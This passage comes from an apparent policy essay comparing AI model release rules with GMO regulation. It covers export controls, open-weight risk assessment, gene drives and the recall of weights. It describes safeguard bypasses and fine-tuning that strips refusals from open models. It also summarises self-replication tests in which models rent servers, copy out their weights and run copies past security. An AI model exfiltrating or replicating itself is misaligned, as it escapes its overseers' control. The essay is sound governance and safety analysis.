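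On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both new models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same code, which suggests that the bypass had added little risk. Its new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

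The suspension showed how quickly a provider can withdraw a model from an API. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide on the day of the order, whereas removing StarLink maize from the food supply took years. But the suspension was crude as a regulatory procedure. Anthropic alone decided when to launch, and the government stepped in afterwards with controls based on nationality, although the problem was a gap in the safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

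Under rules modelled on those for experimental releases, an authority would give written consent for each stage of access and could suspend access if new evidence appeared. The consent could limit the number of customers, the permitted uses and the period, much as consent for a field trial specifies a site and a season. It could also guarantee outside testers a minimum time with the final version, which would fix the problem of the UK institute's shortened testing time. Anthropic has since committed to giving government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. That would improve the evidence, but the company would still decide whether to sell access.

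### Weights on a partner's servers

Customers can often use a model through another company's cloud. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a later model, lists both "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed" services on Google Cloud, which suggests that a model's developer does not always run it.

If a partner holds a copy of the weights under contract, a rule like the GMO exclusion for transfers between contained users could apply, and the partner would take on its own containment duties.

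That exclusion would cover only the transfer of the weights, and the partner's customers would still receive the model's answers. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, distillers spread their requests across developers' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers that obscure information about the user, so that no single company sees the whole pattern. The contract should therefore specify who monitors requests, who can see the records and who can cut off a customer. It should also specify who can switch the model off. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it gave a date for its own services but promised only to restore access on the three partner clouds as quickly as possible.

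### One definition for API and download

The EU AI Act counts both API access and downloads as placing a model on the market, which it defines as first making the model available on the EU market. Recital 97 gives APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as examples. The equivalent in food law would be to put purified vitamin B2 in the same category as the living bacterium that produces it.

One reason for a single definition is that many of the duties that follow, such as those on documentation and copyright, concern how the developer made the model, so the method of delivery makes little difference to them. Another is that the Act leaves some room to consider the method of delivery in its treatment of risk. Recital 110 lists release strategies and the possible removal of safeguards among the factors that influence systemic risk, so a provider of a highly capable model should consider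 them in its assessment.

The drawback is that changing the form of access does not trigger a new procedure. A model is placed on the market only when it is first made available, so a developer that has sold API access for a year and then publishes the weights does not place it on the market again. The developer should update its risk assessment but does not need anyone's consent. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as Pistillo quotes it, asks signatories to make a model available only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", and signatories judge this themselves. By contrast, a company that sells purified vitamin B2 and wants to sell the living modified bacteria that make it for use outdoors would first need a separate consent, and would have to show in its application what the bacteria might do there.

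## Open-weight release treated as deliberate release

Publishing a model's weights meets nearly every part of the European definition of deliberate release. The developer acts on purpose, and once the weights are public, no specific measures limit the model's contact with people. If the GMO rules applied, the developer would first have to apply for written consent and assess what the model could do in the hands of anyone who downloads it. No government asks for such an application. The best way to test the comparison is to draft one and see which parts a developer could complete.

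### The file a developer would submit

Suppose the model is about as good at hacking as the best closed models (those whose weights stay private) were six months ago, and also knows a good deal of biology. The file for its release would follow the environmental risk assessment for a GMO and include monitoring and emergency plans.

| Part of the file | Insect-resistant maize | The AI model | Can the developer fill it in? |
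|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous traits | A protein that kills caterpillars | Finding software flaws; helping someone make a pathogen | Yes, if it also tests altered versions |
| Consequences | Loss of a butterfly colony | Anything from one hacked company to an epidemic | Roughly |
| Receiving environment | The site and the species near it | Any computer powerful enough to run the model | No |
| Likelihood | Pollen counts and flowering dates | How many people would misuse the model, and how skilled they are | Hardly |
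| Management measures | Border rows to catch pollen | Filtered training data; training to refuse; advance warning to defenders | Yes, but most must come before publication |
| Monitoring | Pest tests and farmers' questionnaires | Searches for altered copies; reports of misuse | In part |
| Emergency plan | Destroy the plants and treat the site | Warn possible victims; remove the official download | In part |

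The closest published guide to such a file appeared in November 2026, from Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier framework for frontier AI and marks the protocols that fail once the developer loses control of the model. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on identity checks for users, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. A developer that has published the weights can't apply any of these measures. It also can't force users to install a corrected version, and users can remove any marks that label text or images as machine-made.

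Tse and colleagues would move safeguards to earlier stages and share responsibility for them with the websites that host models. They say developers should filter the training data and test the most harmful version of the model that others could make, while hosting websites should check who downloads models and watch for abuse. They acknowledge that monitoring remains underdeveloped. A developer can examine altered copies on public sites, or infer likely misuse from what people attempt with comparable models offered through APIs, but it can't see how people use its model on private servers.

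The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk, and the developer may publish. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. In the yellow zone, the developer may offer the model to vetted researchers or through an API while considering whether to publish the weights. Z.AI followed this course with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, broader access and the API came next, and the weights came last. This resembles the step-by-step principle for crops, but a field trial can expose the surroundings to just a few plants, and a public download has no such small-scale version. The weights stayed contained until the last stage, when they went directly to public release.

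Z.AI's business includes publishing open models, and under the framework the developer chooses the zone. The framework calls for lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones but doesn't specify how much lower. It also leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, since nobody can cut off a misbehaving agent on its user's own machine the way an API provider can.

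### Some users will look for the harm

The comparison fails at the likelihood entry. An applicant can estimate how much maize pollen will land on a butterfly's food plants because nobody is directing it there. But some of the people who download a model will search for its most harmful use, retrain it for that purpose and pass the result on. The model's typical behaviour is then a poor guide to the risk, and the assessor needs to know the most dangerous version that a determined person could make.

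Tse and colleagues describe four groups, from ordinary users who can't alter a model to well-resourced actors with budgets like a developer's. They warn against assessing each group separately, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users can download. If 10,000 people are able to do this and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. For a popular model, the assessor should assume that somebody will. How likely it is that someone then causes serious harm is a separate question, and nobody has good data on it.

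OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before it released them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff and more than a million dollars of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods on the larger of the two models. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then made it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

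After retraining, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On one set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it always refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. An authority that had tested only the released model would have missed this ability.

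OpenAI still had grounds to publish. On the company's four main biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3, an older closed model of its own, to be below its "high" risk level. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. Extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and no version completed a simulated network attack without hints.

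The test may have understated the danger of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and simple tools, and a real attacker might have got more out of the model. It also overstated the danger relative to rival open models, because they did not retrain those models. A test like this goes out of date as people find better ways to use weights that are already public. OpenAI also designed the test, ran it and decided what the result meant, whereas a GMO applicant has to convince an authority.

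Even so, a capable developer can complete this part of the file. It requires more than the GMO directive, under which a seed company has to show what its plant might do in a field but not what a hostile plant breeder could turn it into.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Once the weights are released, the only safeguards that apply to every user are those built into the model, which are the counterpart of biological containment. The developer would have to report how much further training these safeguards can withstand, rather than an escape rate.

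Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has given the best results so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the data for some of them. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

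A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool, just as a disabled bacterium can get its missing nutrient from other microbes. The attack in the experiment was also small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the attack took roughly 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A single modern AI chip could do that in less than a day, while OpenAI's imagined attacker had more than a million dollars to spend.

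OpenAI's evidence on filtering is less encouraging. For gpt-oss, it filtered out harmful material, especially on biological weapons, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way, and found the two about equally skilled in biology. Halving the data may be too mild, or a larger model may work out the missing material from ordinary biology. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the two models differ in many other ways.

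Tamper-resistant training has a weaker record. Here the developer trains the finished model so that later training will not easily undo its safeguards. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that lasted through hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested this method and a similar one and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them. They warned that evaluations can easily make such defences look more durable than they are. According to Tse and colleagues, methods that train a model to forget dangerous knowledge often hide it instead, and very little further training can bring it back.

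Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work, using harmless examples, may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Such accidental weakening is closer to the way a kill switch stops working in an old bacterial culture.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading open models in 2026 and found that their safeguards rarely kept them from attempting hacking tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, one model occasionally refused a task and the other apparently refused none. TechInformed reported that in a joint British and American test, safeguards also did not stop Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from attempting offensive operations.

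A developer could therefore list safeguards in the file, but at present it could not honestly claim that they would hold against a skilled attacker. The NIH has an agreed pass mark for disabled bacteria, but no regulator has said how much hostile training, measured in tokens or dollars, a model's safeguards should withstand.

### What governments require

The EU AI Act exempts providers of openly licensed general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for the regulator and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A custom licence that restricts some users may not qualify.

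The relief does not extend to models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not the weights are public. Some of these duties make little sense after publication, because the provider can no longer secure the weights and will hear of few incidents. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice recognises this difficulty and emphasises safeguards and documentation before release. The Act does not require providers to obtain consent.

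Someone who significantly modifies a model can become a provider with their own duties. The European Commission's guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. That test may suit companies that rebuild a model for a new market, but removing safeguards takes far less computing, so the rule would usually not cover the people who pose the greatest danger.

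The United States reviews some models before release but exempts open ones. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that led to a voluntary testing framework, which officials showed to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and allows a 30-day government review before release. It explicitly does not restrict open models after release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that the White House had still not published the framework after the briefings, so these details come from people who attended them.

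The exemption may have a practical reason. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that Chinese developers have no interest in the US government's goodwill. But the exemption reverses the approach of GMO law, because open weights get no review even though a developer can't withdraw them, while a model that its provider could switch off may be delayed for a month.

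The exemption may not last. Officials said at the time that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that models exempt at first might face review if their abilities jumped. No extension appears to have followed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in late September the administration unveiled another executive order and an accord with industry, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

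China has come closer to a general procedure, though its aim is mainly to control exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Until the new list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer or license these technologies abroad, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Technology that is already public is exempt. The proposal excludes API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would therefore distinguish API access from a transfer of the technology itself, which the EU AI Act does not do.

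In its answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, so developers could mostly export as soon as they declare it. But the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and it is unclear whether the ban could cover a general model that is very good at writing such code. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

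In GMO terms, the proposal requires notification rather than consent. Exporters have to give the recipient, country, intended use and expected price, which suits a sale to a named buyer better than a public download. The requirement still gives the state a point at which it could refuse. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can shut off the outflow, even though it isn't doing so now.

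Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness against security. In a July speech, President Xi called both for open source and for AI to stay controllable. Webster thinks a model that threatened Chinese computer networks might lead to a clampdown, but that fear of dissidents is unlikely to, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

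### Why publish weights at all

The case for openness is stronger than the case for most GMO field releases, because so many people benefit directly. Scientists studying how a model works often have to examine its internal calculations, which are not normally available through an API. The AISI team that does this research depends partly on open weights. Open weights also let outside experts check a developer's claims about a model, including claims about its safety.

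A hospital can keep patient records private by running an open model on its own machines instead of sending the records to another company. Speakers of small languages can adapt an open model to their language when no large developer would do it for them. Security staff can run one on their own networks during an attack, when they may not want to depend on an outside provider.

Open models also put downward pressure on prices. AISI ran AI agents through a simulated attack on a company network and estimated the cost of each run from the developers' advertised prices. The estimate was about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Low prices help small companies compete, but they also make attacks cheaper to run.

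For governments outside the United States and China, the most important benefit of open weights may be independence. An organisation with its own copy of the weights could not have been cut off the way Fable 5's customers were by the US order in June 2026. Access to future versions is less certain, because Chinese developers publish most of the best open models and their government may one day stop them.

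The economic benefit is harder to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledge that few studies measure the effect of open AI models. They also note that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of such models, though the record is much shorter than for modified crops.

### When similar weights are already public

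The most influential argument for publishing a particular model concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. If people can already download an equally capable model for free, refusing consent for another one protects almost nobody. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before its extra training.

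AISI has measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them in simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. In the simulated networks, it did about as well as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

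This estimate covers only hacking, and the true lag may be shorter because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. But the comparison came too early to show whether open models would match the large jump Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Kimi K3 had not matched it by July. According to TechInformed, in the British and American test it failed all 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome, while the strongest closed models succeeded on an average of 20.

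Open models lag the best closed ones by months, which gives defenders time to repair their systems. AISI regards that time as valuable. Publishing a model as good as the best closed ones would remove it, while publishing one that only equals GLM-5.2 adds little risk. Preserving that time is the strongest reason for treating the leading open model differently from the tenth-best.

Marginal risk can also mislead if each release is compared only with the last. Suppose a dozen successive models each score 3 points higher than the one before on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Each passes as a small increase, but together they add 36 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. GMO law is less prone to this problem because it compares a modified crop with its unmodified parent, which stays the same as more modified crops reach the market.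 It also requires an assessment of cumulative effects. An AI regulator could similarly compare each new model with those available on a fixed date.

A fair comparison of models would include cost and ease of use as well as capability. A new model that is no more capable than an existing one may still add risk if it runs on a laptop and the existing one needs a room full of servers.

### Licensing and free speech

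In the United States, a law that required consent to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing something until an official agrees. The usual precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley mathematics student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The State Department used export rules to refuse him permission to share it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that the district court ruled for Bernstein, holding that source code is speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional.

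Weights are less clearly speech than source code, which people write for other people to read. Nobody reads billions of numbers to find out what a programmer thinks. One Lawfare article nevertheless argues that language models have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, disagrees on the grounds that a chatbot's opinion about, say, the best Beatle may be one that nobody at the company holds, so it isn't well described as a message from one person to another. The article still accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

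Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the Constitution probably does not protect weights, but still class a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, whether or not courts treat weights as speech.

The European GMO procedure would need major changes to meet that standard. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing body must decide within a short, fixed time and bear the burden of proof, and that a court must be able to rule promptly. The GMO directive puts the burden of proof on the applicant and lets the authority pause or overrun its deadlines.

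### Whether consent would amount to a ban

Delay alone could make a consent rule work like a ban. The GMO directive allows seven months even for an uncontested product. An open model that starts out 4 to 7 months behind the frontier would be 11 to 14 months behind after that wait. Few people would want it by then, and developers in other countries would have published better ones. Many crop developers gave up on Europe even though they could expect their seed to stay useful for a decade or more.

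A shorter deadline would fix this, but the standard of proof is a harder problem. If an authority refused consent unless the developer showed that the model's safeguards would survive hostile training, the rule would ban every model with a dangerous ability, whatever its deadlines, because no developer can show that today. A developer could still get consent by showing that even the worst altered version would not be dangerous, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. That gets harder as models improve, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might one day reach OpenAI's "high" level.

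If the authority asked about marginal risk instead, most releases would pass easily. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025, and very few could have been near the frontier. A consent rule could exempt any model that, even after worst-case retraining, did no better on dangerous tasks than models already public on a fixed date. That would leave perhaps a handful a year to review. The EU's quick check for category 1 gene-edited plants is a rough precedent.

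For the few models above the line, the authority should sometimes refuse consent, since requiring consent would otherwise be pointless. Refusal would mainly affect people who need the best model on their own machines. Many of them could use an older open model or an API, but a hospital that can't send its data out, or a government that fears being cut off, would have good reason to object. A refusal could also be temporary. Once defenders had used the closed version to find and repair flaws, the same weights might be much less dangerous to publish, so the authority could set a date to reconsider.

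The harder objection is that a refusal binds only developers under the authority's jurisdiction. Most of the capable open models come from China, so a European or American consent rule could leave local developers waiting while their rivals' weights kept circulating. The rule would still have some effect if local developers were about to publish something new. American companies currently hold the most dangerous weights and keep them closed, so a consent rule would matter most if one of those companies decided to release them.

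## How organisms and model weights spread, and whether they can be recalled

An authority that mistakenly consents to a release needs to know whether anyone can undo it. For organisms, that depends largely on their capacity to survive, persist and pass on their genes. The National Research Council's 1987 report also emphasised this capacity, according to the National Academies. Many modified organisms lack it outdoors and die out on their own. A model's weights continue to exist as long as one person keeps the file, but they have no effect until somebody pays to run them.

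### Genes that fade

Suppose a few modified insects get into a wild population, and each carrier of the new gene leaves 10% fewer offspring than other insects. Biologists call this a fitness cost, *s*, of 0.1. While the gene is rare, the share of insects that carry it is multiplied by about (1 − *s*) each generation, so an initial share of 1% falls to 0.9% after one generation and about 0.12% after 20.

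Twenty generations take less than two years for a mosquito that breeds once a month, and 20 years for an annual weed. If 0.12% of 100 million insects still carry a gene after that time, there are 120,000 carriers, so a gene can be disappearing while its carriers are still far too numerous for anyone to collect.

A gene's effect on reproduction also depends on where the plant grows. In a ditch that crews spray with glyphosate, a resistance gene might raise the number of offspring by 10% instead of lowering it. Its share of the population would then grow from 1% to more than 6% in 20 generations.

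### Genes that spread despite the harm they do

An animal with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so a gene can spread even if it harms its carriers. The most studied drives use the gene-editing system CRISPR. The drive includes instructions for Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA, and for a guide that leads Cas9 to the matching place on the other chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive from the first chromosome, so it ends up with two copies. Because this happens in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, nearly all the offspring inherit the drive.

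Let *c* be the share of these cells in which the conversion works. In a stable population, a carrier and its mate leave two surviving offspring on average. Normally one of the two would inherit the gene, but with a drive the average is 1 + *c*. While the drive is rare, it spreads if (1 + *c*)(1 − *s*) is greater than 1, where *s* is the fitness cost.

With *c* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.1, the drive's frequency multiplies by 1.71 each generation. If one mosquito in 10,000 carries it at the start, about 2% carry it ten generations later. Without the drive, the same gene would fall to about one in 29,000. The drive would still spread if its carriers had 40% fewer offspring, because it stops spreading only when the reduction reaches about 47%.

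The formula leaves out resistance and the chance that a handful of insects all die before they breed. Resistance can arise when a cell repairs the cut without copying the drive and leaves a changed site that Cas9 no longer recognises. Insects that inherit the changed site are protected. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) modelled drives that alter a population. They found that resistance would keep a drive from reaching every member of a large population, but that even the least effective drives reported by then were likely to be highly invasive.

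Some gene drives may be easier to recall than others. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* compares drives by their invasion threshold, the frequency above which a drive tends to spread and below which it tends to decline. CRISPR drives that spread by copying themselves can have a threshold at or near zero. Another kind, based on underdominance, makes insects that carry both modified and ordinary genes less fit than insects that carry only one type. Its threshold is about 50% if the drive doesn't reduce fitness in any other way. Recalling such a drive is at least conceivable, because people could release enough ordinary insects to push its frequency below the threshold. Recalling a drive with a threshold near zero would require removing practically every carrier.

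### Cages before fields

The step-by-step principle depends on small trials staying small, but a CRISPR drive might spread beyond its trial. The World Health Organization's pathway for modified mosquitoes therefore starts with physical confinement, as *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* explains. In its press release *Inside the science* (2026), Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops drives against malaria mosquitoes, describes moving from small laboratory cages to larger indoor enclosures that mimic natural conditions.

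*Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* reports on a drive that disrupts *doublesex*, a gene involved in sexual development, in the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. The drive eliminated the populations in large indoor cages within a year, and no resistance emerged. Cage experiments can't show what happens when mosquitoes migrate, or how their disappearance affects the animals that eat them.

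Transmission Zero, a programme led from Imperial College London and two Tanzanian institutes, plans to first test its modified mosquitoes outdoors without a gene drive. Dunning's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes mosquitoes that make two extra molecules in their gut. These slow the malaria parasite but also shorten the mosquito's life, so without a drive the modification should die out on its own. The team keeps the drive in a separate strain and plans to add it only if the modification proves safe and effective. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2025) reports that Tanzanian mosquitoes of this type suppressed parasites taken from infected children and passed on the modification efficiently when another strain supplied Cas9.

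This plan uses the (1 − *s*) model as a safety measure. It tests the cargo well but the drive hardly at all, so a complete drive would still be largely untested when first released outdoors.

Gene-drive mosquitoes have never been released in the wild, as an interview in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision (2026) confirmed. Regulation is one reason, but *Finding the perfect promoter for Cas9 in homing gene drives* attributes the lack of releases largely to problems with how well the drives work. Transmission Zero planned to finish its application for the first trials by the end of 2026 and to begin them, without a drive, in 2027. A Nation headline reads *Gene drive mosquitoes set for 2029 release to fight malaria*, while the scientist interviewed in New Vision hoped for trials by 2030. Uganda currently has no planned releases, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs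 Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*.

On 11 August 2025 Target Malaria released 16,000 mosquitoes in Burkina Faso, modified without a gene drive to produce almost only male offspring. The project had biosafety, environmental and community approval, but the authorities ordered it to stop about a week later. Uganda's The Independent reported that the government sent a team to spray insecticide over the release area and kill the insects still in the laboratory. This is probably about as close as anyone will get to recalling a flying insect, and it was possible because the release was recent, small and confined to one area.

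Critics of caution point out that waiting also does harm. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and Africa bore 95% of the burden. The persistence that rules out recalling a gene drive is also its intended benefit. Think Global Health argues that a drive would sustain its own effect, so countries would depend less on paying for nets and spraying every year.

### Sending a second gene after the first

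If a drive did cause harm, biologists might release another modification to stop it. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* tested mosquitoes that carry an "anti-drive", a gene for a protein that blocks Cas9. The anti-drive inhibited the *doublesex* drive in medium-sized cages, though the study concluded that larger cages were necessary. Another proposal is to release a second drive that cuts out the first one's cargo. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* objects that the second drive would leave its own synthetic genes in the population.

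Either method could limit the damage, but neither would restore the population to what it was. Both also need more work before the original release, because a team that starts breeding an anti-drive after something goes wrong could be many mosquito generations behind.

### Recalling a file

Model weights spread more simply than organisms. A file with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. The copy is exact, and the recipient can verify this. Disks fail, but an owner who keeps a backup loses nothing. In terms of the gene model, a stored file has no fitness cost. The number of copies changes only when people or programs make or delete them.

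A model is completely recalled only if every holder deletes their copy. If 1,000 people hold a model and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. On average, ten people would keep their copies, and any of them could publish the model again.

| Holders | Chance that each deletes | Copies left on average | Chance that none is left |
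|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 10 | 0.005% |

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because the people who most want to misuse a model are the least likely to delete it. Still, the table suggests that a developer who shares weights with ten contracted partners has a realistic chance of recalling every copy, while one who publishes them does not.

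If a recall deletes 990 of a model's 1,000 copies, whether the remaining ten matter depends on the harm. The damage from a model that produces defamatory pictures grows roughly with the number of users, so the recall removes most of it. But if the worry is that one group will use the model to build a weapon, the recall may achieve nothing, because a single remaining copy could be enough.

### What limits a model after release

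A bacterium finds its own food, but a model runs only if somebody provides chips and electricity. If a server that can run a large model rents for $20 an hour, keeping one copy running all year costs about $175,000. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because others lack the computing power and skill to run or retrain them. This protection weakens as chips get cheaper and people compress models to fit smaller machines.

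Websites that host models can also take them down. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board, but copies remained available elsewhere. Removal makes a model harder to find, which probably deters mainly casual users.

Most people stop using a model once a better one is free, so use of an old model declines even without a recall. The old model also becomes less useful for hacking as people install security updates. The biological risk lasts longer, because instructions that would help someone grow a pathogen this year will still work in ten years, and the human body can't be updated like software.

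### Models that copy themselves

All of these limits assume that a person decides to copy and run the model. *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model could do this alone. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, covered obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a server, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in 9 when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

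Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University ran a more direct test in the same year. They gave 32 AI systems access to their own files and told them to produce a separate working copy. Eleven succeeded without human help, including one small enough for a personal computer. The test left out the hardest parts, because the systems did not have to steal their weights or pay for a server. The UK institute later reported that success rates on its own self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. All of these models are now old, and current ones handle much longer tasks, so the results are better read as a lower bound on what current systems can do.

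If models could reliably copy themselves, their weights would spread by arithmetic similar to a gene drive's. Let *R* be the average number of new working copies that each running copy sets up before somebody shuts it down. If *R* is 0.9, a thousand copies shrink to about 120 after 20 rounds of copying, but if *R* is 1.2, they grow to about 38,000, provided there are enough suitable servers.

Deletion by well-meaning holders would then matter much less, since copies could appear on machines whose owners had never heard of the model. The cost of computing would still limit growth, but the model might cover it by earning or stealing money, or avoid it by breaking into servers. The companies that rent out chips would become an important barrier, so models' difficulty with identity checks is one of the more reassuring results in *RepliBench*, though it may not last. A closed model could also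 escape without anyone stealing it if it could copy itself past its developer's security.

### Theft as an escape

For now, model weights leave a developer because people take them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on a public message board. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people kept sharing them. Under the GMO rules, giving the weights to researchers would have been a permitted transfer between contained users, and the leak would have been an accident.

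A spy who steals model weights has good reason to keep them secret, so there may be only one unauthorised holder, unlike after a leak. But that holder may be a hostile state with plenty of chips. The developer may also not notice the theft, because the original stays in place, while a laboratory can discover that a vial is missing by counting its stock.

The duty to report an accident would transfer well to AI. A developer that immediately told the authority which model had leaked, what it could do and who might have it would give possible victims some time to prepare. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, a safeguard with no close biological match. This protection fails if the thief also gets the key, or copies the weights from a chip's memory while the model is running.

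### Permits for one place

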